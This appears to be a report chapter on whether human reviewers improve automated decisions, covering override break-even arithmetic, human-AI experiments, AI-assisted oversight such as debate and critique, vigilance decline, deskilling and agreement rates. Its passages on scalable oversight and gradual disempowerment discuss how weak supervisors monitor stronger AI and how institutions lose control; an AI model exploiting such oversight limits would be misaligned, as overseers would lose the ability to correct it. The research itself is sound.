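The break-even condition does not include the reviewer's own accuracy. A benefits officer who would decide just 70 percent of cases correctly alone can still reduce errors by overriding the software only when a document contradicts its records. Suppose the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the officer corrects 10 percent of those errors and wrongly overrides one correct output in 1,000. In every 1,000 cases, the officer then corrects five decisions and introduces about one error.

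This officer is useful because the document contains information the software does not have. Campagner and colleagues call such situations "broken leg" cases, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

The danger is that reviewers will see exceptions too often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac of judges in Virginia who could depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice. The judges' departures were related to defendants' age, employment, marital status and race, and black defendants tended to get longer sentences. Some departures may therefore have reflected bias rather than exceptional circumstances.

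An organisation should also check whether its staff are less accurate than the system. In a field trial with 1,891 cases, judges who saw a widely used risk tool's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time and made about as many errors as judges who did not see them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a further analysis found that the tool's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judges did.

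A weaker reviewer can also add value where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A clerk who could not plan an efficient delivery route can still see that a proposed route leaves out a customer. But *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which discusses AI in university mathematics, argues that this advantage disappears in open-ended work, such as unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments, where a checker needs full competence. A student who can recite the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it may be unable to tell whether an AI's proof applies it correctly. The student may not notice this difficulty, because people who misjudge their own understanding do not know when they need to check. Among automated decisions, a reviewer can easily check whether a payslip exceeds an income limit, but not whether a child is safe at home.

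Some errors are obvious, such as refusing a pension because the software recorded the applicant's age as seven. Hardly any correct refusals look like that. If the software is wrong in 1 percent of cases, a reviewer who catches only the most absurd fifth of its errors still helps as long as the false override rate is below 0.2 percent. However, a simple automatic rule could catch an impossible age more cheaply, so the reviewer is worth paying only to catch absurd errors that nobody thought to write a rule for.

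For value judgements, it is less clear what it would mean for a system to be more accurate than a person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) argues that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions about human preferences. That is plausible when people speak about their own preferences. But a housing officer who decides whether illness excuses a missed deadline is speaking for the public, and another officer might decide differently. So the authority still has to say which questions it leaves to officers' judgement.

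### When mistakes are not equally costly

If a correction has benefit B and a spoiled decision does harm C, review is worthwhile when ecB > (1 − e)fC. In the first example, the reviewer corrected 30 decisions and spoiled 47.5, so B would have to be more than about 1.6 times C.

Suppose the 1,000 cases are all refusals of housing aid. A correction gives aid to someone who is entitled to it, while a false override gives it to someone who is not. An authority that considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful grant should keep the reviewer, even though the total number of mistakes goes up. If only 1 percent of the refusals are wrong, the same reviewer corrects six and wrongly overrides 49.5, so a wrongful refusal would have to be more than eight times as bad as a wrongful grant to justify keeping the reviewer.

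Harm to the organisation may differ from harm to the people affected. Lehner and Yeo give the example of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In September 2023, a report found that its taxis had 94 percent fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven taxis. About a week later, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, which a human driver would not have done. California withdrew the company's licence.

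Lehner and Yeo also give an invented example of cancer screening. Using AI raises the average value of the outcomes from 0.18 to 0.40. But in 1 percent of cases, a doctor using the AI misses a cancer that the same doctor would have found unaided. Once the model includes the blame for such errors and some smaller effects, the value to the clinic falls to 0.15, which is lower than without AI. A clinic in this position might keep a reviewer who prevents embarrassing mistakes but causes a larger number of ordinary ones. That would protect the clinic but harm its patients, so anyone who defends a reviewer on the grounds that some errors are worse than others should say for whom they are worse.

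### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. The paper measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

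The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One group of researchers used the same design for three tasks, two of which show this difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying images of birds, people were 81 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves.

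Most of those experiments predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

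Better AI has therefore not solved the problem, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to, since a more accurate system leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct. The averages hide very large differences between experiments and combine accuracy with other measures, such as speed and creative quality, so an organisation cannot use them to determine whether its own reviewers help. They do, however, shift the burden of proof to those who claim that human review is useful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where the AI is already stronger and its answers can be evaluated, people have repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration.

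One such design gives people and AI different parts of a task, and combinations that did this performed better in the 2026 analysis. This finding is exploratory, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

### Using AI to help people check AI

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. One proposed solution is to have AI help the supervisor.

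The simplest way to help reviewers is to let them question the system. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people on two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered 55 percent correctly on their own and 71 percent after questioning an OpenAI model from 2023. The model alone answered 75 percent correctly, so participants would have done better by accepting all of its answers. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall.

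An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people who questioned a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse. Participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model does not.

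Another proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. A single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, did not help. When the researchers combined the weighted votes of several people on each debate, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

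These are real gains for people with no expertise, but a coin toss would score 50 percent. Someone who is right 58 or even 65 percent of the time should not have a general power to override an accurate system. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, although that fall could be due to chance.

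Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such differences. In their experiments, one AI solved a programming or logic problem, a second criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. In the terms used above, c rose while f stayed roughly the same, which is the change a weak reviewer needs. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

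Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and all the judges were AI systems working on problems with definite answers. Still, an organisation could ask the same two questions before it buys an AI assistant for its reviewers: does the assistant recognise the system's errors better than they do, and will they check what it tells them?

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and people 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3 percent of the time. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

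The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. The most successful design showed only the AI's search results and quotations from the sources. With it, people's accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on those it had misjudged. Combining these assisted verdicts with the AI's confident ones gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 percent.

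In this experiment, people who were much less accurate than the AI still improved the final result by judging only 15 percent of the sentences, with several people judging each one. The AI made about 236 errors, but roughly 125 of them were in sentences it was confident about, so nobody had a chance to correct them. In a later round, when the participants had more practice and were 82.7 percent accurate alone, the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

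*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar contrast when people checked AI answers about a document. AI-written explanations made them worse at detecting wrong answers, while passages retrieved from the document saved time without that drawback. The paper suggests that for more complicated questions, people may be more accurate when sent to the whole document.

Dividing a difficult review into small steps can also make it easier, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) warns that this introduces new errors, citing experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. A benefits officer who checks only the arithmetic may approve a correct calculation based on the wrong person's income.

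Most of this research concerns training and evaluating AI models, not decisions about people, and it is still largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### Removing the reviewer or narrowing the task

If a reviewer's overrides add more errors than they correct, and the corrected errors are not serious enough to make up for this, the obvious response is to take away the power to override. Huq's argument that review adds new errors while removing old ones is strongest here. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Rambachan's analysis of bail decisions, which supports taking away that power in some cases only. Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting a model decide the cases where such mistakes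 occurred gave better results than leaving every case to the judges. Letting the model decide every case gave better or worse results depending on how one weighed crime against detention.

*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping people involved. The first is that an AI that checks its own work will miss the errors it makes consistently. This justifies an outside check, but not necessarily by a person who also cannot recognise those errors. The second is that important decisions need someone who understands them and accepts responsibility for them. A reviewer who cannot tell a right output from a wrong one lacks that understanding and would be there mainly to take the blame.

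The alternative is to give the reviewer a narrower task. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and achieving better results with the system than either could alone. A reviewer who cannot manage the third may still manage the first. Jain and colleagues' design is close to the first level, because people decided only the cases in which the AI was unsure.

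Another option is to limit the answers a reviewer can choose. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of answers that is very likely to contain the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people were more accurate with this restriction than without it. However, when the right answer is missing from the set, the person cannot choose it.

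An organisation can also limit the grounds for an override. Suppose that 20 of the 50 errors in the first example come from false records, such as another person's conviction, and that the reviewer may override the software only by identifying a document that contradicts the software's records. The reviewer catches 18 of those 20 errors, misses the other 30 and wrongly overrides two correct decisions.

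| | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer who may override for any reason | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Reviewer who must identify a contradicting document | 18 | 2 | 34 |

In this invented example, the restricted reviewer catches fewer errors than the unrestricted one, but half as many decisions end up wrong. The rule harms claimants whose cases are unusual in ways that no document records. The organisation could let the reviewer refer such cases to a more expert colleague, but not decide them.

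People can also contribute knowledge of one part of a question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts who cannot identify the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist, for example, might be able to say only that a patient's problem is not the heart. These partial answers are enough to estimate a system's accuracy. Suppose software sends patients to one of five departments, and for each patient a specialist rules out one of the four wrong departments, chosen at random. When the software is wrong, there is a one in four chance that the specialist rules out the department it chose. If specialists rule out 3 percent of the software's choices, the software is wrong about 12 percent of the time.

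In other kinds of work, the AI can look for problems while people decide how much each one matters. A 2026 trial of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and conference organisers. Respondents preferred the AI's reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but said the AI had difficulty judging which problems were most important.

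Narrowing reviewers' task is better than removing their power to override when the organisation can identify a kind of error they reliably recognise and can send them the cases where it occurs. Otherwise, removing that power will prevent more mistakes than another training course is likely to. Either decision can become outdated, because reviewers improve with practice and, as the system becomes more accurate, fewer false overrides are enough to cancel the benefit of the correct ones. An organisation that upgrades its software therefore needs to recalculate the break-even point.

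## How vigilance and skill decline when automation is reliable

The break-even condition treats the catch rate as fixed, but reviewers can get worse at catching errors because the software makes so few. Within a single session, attention fades when a person watches for something that hardly ever happens, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Over days or weeks of correct outputs, reviewers come to expect the next output to be correct and check it less, a habit called complacency. Over months or years without practice, they lose the skill to decide cases themselves. A break may restore attention but will not bring back a lost skill, so an organisation has to know which of these three processes it is dealing with.

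### Attention within a session

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Occasionally the pointer made a double jump, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 percent in each half-hour after that.

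Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from such research that even a highly motivated person supervising an automated industrial plant cannot keep an effective watch for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour. This overstates Mackworth's results, since his observers still noticed more than 70 percent of the double jumps at the end. Managers commonly try to keep operators attentive by requiring them to fill in a log. But as Bainbridge rightly points out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A benefits officer can likewise tick a box marked "file read" without taking in the file.

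Unlike the double jump in Mackworth's task, which is over in a moment, a case file stays open until the reviewer closes it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same point about breast screening, where the image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. However, people also miss rare things that stay in view.

### Why people miss rare errors

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. People missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Radiologists and airport security officers also show this low-prevalence effect, and their targets are often even rarer. In North America, breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

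Suppose each image is a case and each target is a machine error. At Wolfe's rates, a reviewer of 1,000 cases would miss 35 of 500 errors when errors are common and 3 of 10 when they are rare. Fewer errors get through, so more reliable software is still an improvement. But an organisation that assumed the miss rate stayed at 7 percent when errors became rare would expect fewer than one to get through, not three.

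Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that when targets are rare, people mainly become less willing to report them, and their ability to tell targets from other things changes much less. Searchers demand more evidence before reporting a target and may also give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that they look at fewer objects in each image. False alarms usually become less common too. A reviewer of automated decisions would therefore catch a smaller share of the errors and wrongly override a smaller share of the correct decisions.

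Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which the effect was stronger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, apparently because a long run of confirmed "nothing here" answers taught them that targets were rare. Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time sometimes do the opposite and start to include milder examples of a category as clear ones become rare.

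Most reviewers of automated decisions get little feedback. An officer who no longer sees serious mistakes might therefore start overriding outputs for trivial reasons, which would raise the false override rate instead of lowering the catch rate. All this research is on pictures and simple classifications, so it doesn't show which will happen in a benefits office.

### Trust that grows with a good record

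*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on how people monitor automated systems and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while software monitored the engine gauges. They had to step in whenever the software missed a fault. They noticed about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did well even when reliability was constant.

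Changes in an automated system's reliability give people a reason to keep checking it, and without them people can settle on a low level of checking. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if complacency is a way of dividing limited attention, because experts have limited attention too.

To some extent, checking less is reasonable. Suppose the benefits officer's proper checks take 12 minutes each and catch 80 percent of errors. If the software is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the officer finds an error every two and a half hours of checking on average. If it is wrong in 0.5 percent of cases, finding one takes 50 hours. An officer with other work to do will naturally spend those hours on that work, and may be right to. This becomes a problem when the organisation still counts every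 case as checked.

In laboratory experiments, complacency appears within about half an hour. A reviewer at work may see thousands of correct outputs over several weeks, and their trust probably keeps growing over that time, but the experiments were too short to measure how much.

### Bainbridge's argument about skill

Bainbridge's paper describes how designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. An experienced operator may therefore become inexperienced after years of monitoring. Taking over also requires more skill than average, because it tends to happen when something unusual is going on.

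The same would apply to an officer who decided benefit claims by hand for ten years and has since approved the software's decisions. The officer can probably still recognise a wrong income figure. But when the software fails on an unusual claim, such as one from a self-employed applicant with income in two countries, the officer has to apply rules they have not used for years.

New staff are in a worse position. Bainbridge argued that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching cannot replace practice. She reported concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

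Bainbridge also described the monitoring job as "very boring but very responsible". At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

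The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients they examined without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms.

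This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patient. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest drops, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

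Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience and still performed almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without AI, which is closer to complacency than to lost skill.

In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. Either their own performance had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or changes in patients and workload had lowered detection both with and without AI.

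*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that medical AI causes deskilling, and two further studies of colonoscopy did not find deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

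| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once they no longer had it, neither group's results differed significantly from its results before AI. But for the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a moderate loss is possible.

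Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that AI may cause a decline that disappears once doctors stop using it. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), does not fit this explanation well. It found that detection without AI did not decline at a centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy units for three years, although the extra years of experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

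The evidence that AI quickly erodes doctors' skill is therefore weak. None of these studies tested the slower loss that worried Bainbridge, because none followed doctors who had gone years without working unaided.

Aviation offers some evidence about which skills fade. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Case review consists almost entirely of thinking, which suggests that reviewers' skills may also be at risk. The study did not follow the pilots over time, so it could not measure how much skill they had lost.

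### A decline that nobody notices

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases a month and wrongly overrides 0.5 percent of correct outputs. Suppose also that, over several years, the share of the software's errors that the reviewer catches falls from 80 to 20 percent. How noticeable this decline is depends on how often the software errs.

| | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine error rate 10%** | | |
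| Overrides a month | 84.5 | 24.5 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 80 |
| **Machine error rate 0.5%** | | |
| Overrides a month | 9 | 6 |
| Errors that get through | 1 | 4 |

When the reviewer's performance declines, overrides fall by 60 a month if the software is unreliable, and any manager would ask why. If the software is reliable, they fall by only three, from nine to six. Even if the reviewer were as good as ever, chance alone would produce six or fewer overrides in about one month in five. A manager who compared whole years would see overrides drop from 108 to 72, but might think the software had improved.

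Meanwhile, the number of undetected errors rises from 12 to 48 a year. The organisation will find out about them only if the people affected complain or someone rechecks their cases.

The decline matters most if the software suddenly gets worse, for instance after a faulty update. If its error rate jumps to 10 percent, the reviewer the organisation kept for such an emergency will let 80 errors through in the first month, instead of 20. The errors might make the reviewer more vigilant, but only after the reviewer has noticed some of them.

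### Seeded errors as practice

Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare. Adding known mistakes to the reviewer's queue makes errors more common, which might help reviewers catch a larger share of them. These seeded errors can also be used to measure the catch rate.

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven tried by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing responses and using pairs of searchers. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

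In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary trials, 10 percent of the displays contained a T and students got no feedback. Adding 50 trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, whether the extra trials came in one block or were scattered throughout. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent, and students took about 8 percent longer to decide that there was no T.

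In later experiments by the same team, students searched for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. The extra trials had directed students' attention to particular shapes instead of making their search more thorough. Seeded errors that all involve wrong income figures may therefore not help a benefits officer notice that a file contains another person's criminal record, and it is impossible to seed a kind of error that nobody has anticipated.

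Seeding also takes time. If the software is wrong in 1 percent of cases, raising the apparent error rate to 10 percent requires ten seeded errors for every 100 real cases.

Airports already use a version of this method called threat image projection. It inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells the screener immediately afterwards that the threat was fictitious. Airports use it to train screeners and to identify those who need more training. Becker and colleagues think it may also help screeners find real threats, but their experiments do not establish this. Screeners can still perform terribly in places that use it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a 95 percent miss rate from a news report on covert tests at American airports. The testers were trying to avoid detection, and not everything they carried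 went through an X-ray machine, so the figure is not a fair measure of image projection.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. An organisation that already has two independent reviewers may therefore gain little from inserting test cases.

Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers about each seeded error as soon as they answer, as airports do, should reduce this loss of trust. It also stops a fictitious refusal from reaching a real applicant.

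### Rotation and unaided practice

Rest counteracts the vigilance decrement. When Mackworth's observers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline. Rotation can be difficult in a control room because, according to Bainbridge, manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process is doing. Reviewers who handle separate files can take turns more easily. But a reviewer who comes back from a break still expects the next output to be correct, so rest alone is unlikely to prevent complacency.

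Doing the task by hand may help more. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy ran an experiment in 1996 with a similar flight simulation, in which some participants took over the engine gauges from the software for ten minutes. After the software resumed control, they noticed more of its failures than people who had never taken over. The experiment lasted only three half-hour sessions, so it does not show how often people would need to repeat this over months of work.

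Bainbridge similarly proposed that operators maintain their skill by taking hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or by practicing on a simulator where that is impractical. For a benefits office, this could mean that each officer decides five claims a week without the software. At 30 minutes each, the claims would take two and a half hours, or about 8 percent of a 30-hour week. The officer should then see a reliable answer to each claim, since Bainbridge argues that knowledge develops through feedback as well as use.

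The Polish results are a reason not to expect too much from scheduled work without AI. Those doctors worked unaided far more often than any such schedule would require, and their detection rate still fell, although it is uncertain whether the fall was real and whether AI caused it.

Training can also affect how carefully people check automated advice. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people who experienced failures of a diagnostic aid while learning to use it later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail. Some of them still followed wrong advice.

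No single measure addresses all three processes. Rotation has the best evidence for sustaining attention within a session. Unaided practice is the most sensible protection against losing skill, though nobody has tested it on reviewers over several years. Seeded errors keep reviewers expecting mistakes, provided the seeded errors resemble real ones.

### When an institution loses the people who could take over

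An organisation can lose its ability to decide cases even if none of its staff forget anything, because staff retire and their replacements have only ever supervised software. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar but much broader argument about economies and governments, which have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and staff offices. Each decision to replace people with AI may be reasonable, and organisations that hold back lose out to competitors. But as institutions need people less, people lose influence over them, even if no AI system seizes power.

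Officials may keep the formal right to take a decision back from an automated system after they have lost the ability to make it themselves. For example, a housing authority could keep a rule that officials may switch off the software at any time. But if nobody left at the authority can assess an application, switching it off means nobody gets housing aid, so officials will keep it running even when they have good reason to distrust it.

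Some governments have reversed course. The Home Office gave up its visa streaming tool, and Michigan agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud. Neither had to rebuild a profession from nothing, because the Home Office's staff had been deciding visa applications all along and Michigan still had people reviewing some of its fraud cases.

Aviation is a better counterexample. Decades after Bainbridge's warning about later generations of operators, airlines still produce pilots who can fly by hand, because they pay for simulators and regulators insist on training. So institutions can preserve skills if they choose to. Airlines have a strong reason to do so, because a crash is public and they cannot ignore it. A benefits agency has much less reason to pay for skills it seldom uses, because a claimant it wrongly refuses may never find out that the software made a mistake.

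Another objection is that some skills are not worth preserving. Few people regret that accountants no longer add up long columns by hand, since calculators do it better and a faulty one is easy to replace. This is true of some skills, but the objection does not apply where an organisation would have to continue without its software, for instance because a court had ruled the software unlawful. *Gradual Disempowerment* also argues from incentives and history and does not measure how quickly institutions lose capacity, so it does not show how urgent the problem is for any particular agency.

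Keeping a small group of skilled people may be enough to rebuild a workforce. Suppose an authority would need 80 caseworkers to manage without its software, and each skilled caseworker can train three newcomers in six months, who can then train others. Starting with five skilled caseworkers, the authority would have 20 after six months and 80 after a year. If it had kept none, it would first have to find someone elsewhere who can still do the work.

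## What a high rate of agreement shows

An organisation can easily calculate the agreement rate by counting how many final decisions match the machine's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, notes that the rate does not capture whether people were right to agree. Yet critics often treat a high rate as proof of rubber-stamping, and an organisation may point to its overrides as proof that review works.

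The rest of the cases are overrides, which include both caught errors and false overrides:

override rate = ec + (1 − e)f

The override rate gives only the sum of the two.

Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 20 (2 percent) wrong. One reviewer reads every file and overrides only the 20 wrong decisions. Another overrides 2 percent of decisions at random. The table shows each reviewer's average results.

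| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 20 | 0.4 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 0 | 19.6 |
| Total overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 0 | 39.2 |

The careful reviewer corrects every error, while the random one nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions. Someone who approved everything without reading it would have an agreement rate of 100 percent, only two points higher than the careful reviewer's.

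### What the rate reveals when the error rate is known

The rate of agreement is more informative once the organisation knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose the software still makes 20 errors in the 1,000 cases, but the reviewer overrides only five decisions, or 0.5 percent. Even if all five overrides were corrections, 15 errors remain, so at least three quarters of the errors were missed and at least 1.5 percent of all decisions are wrong.

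If the override rate is lower than the error rate, e, the difference between them is the minimum share of cases that stay wrong. The catch rate is at most the override rate divided by e, which is 25 percent here, with five overrides and 20 errors. It may be much lower. If a recheck finds that only three of the five overrides were right, the reviewer caught three of the 20 errors, or 15 percent.

The same subtraction can also show how often a reviewer overrode correct decisions. A reviewer who overrides 5 percent of cases when the software is wrong in 2 percent must have overridden a correct decision in at least 3 percent. When the two rates are equal, as they are for both reviewers in the table, the minimum is zero for both missed errors and mistaken overrides.

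The organisation has to estimate e without relying on the overrides. If it counts an output as wrong only when a reviewer has overridden it, every known error will be one that a reviewer caught, and the catch rate will seem perfect. It needs to recheck a random sample of outputs, including those that reviewers approved, and the sample has to be fairly large. If a recheck of 500 outputs finds ten errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 3.6 percent. If the true error rate is 1 percent, an override rate of 0.5 percent would show only that at least half of the errors passed review.

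*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, even if the official process describes them as a reviewer. This is true if the person has seen enough cases. At an error rate of 2 percent, 150 cases will include at least one error about 95 percent of the time. At 0.1 percent, it takes about 3,000 cases to reach the same probability, so a reviewer who has approved 500 in a row may have had nothing to correct.

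### Easy cases, selected cases and earlier influence

Reviewers often agree with a machine because the case is easy and they would have given the same answer themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own.

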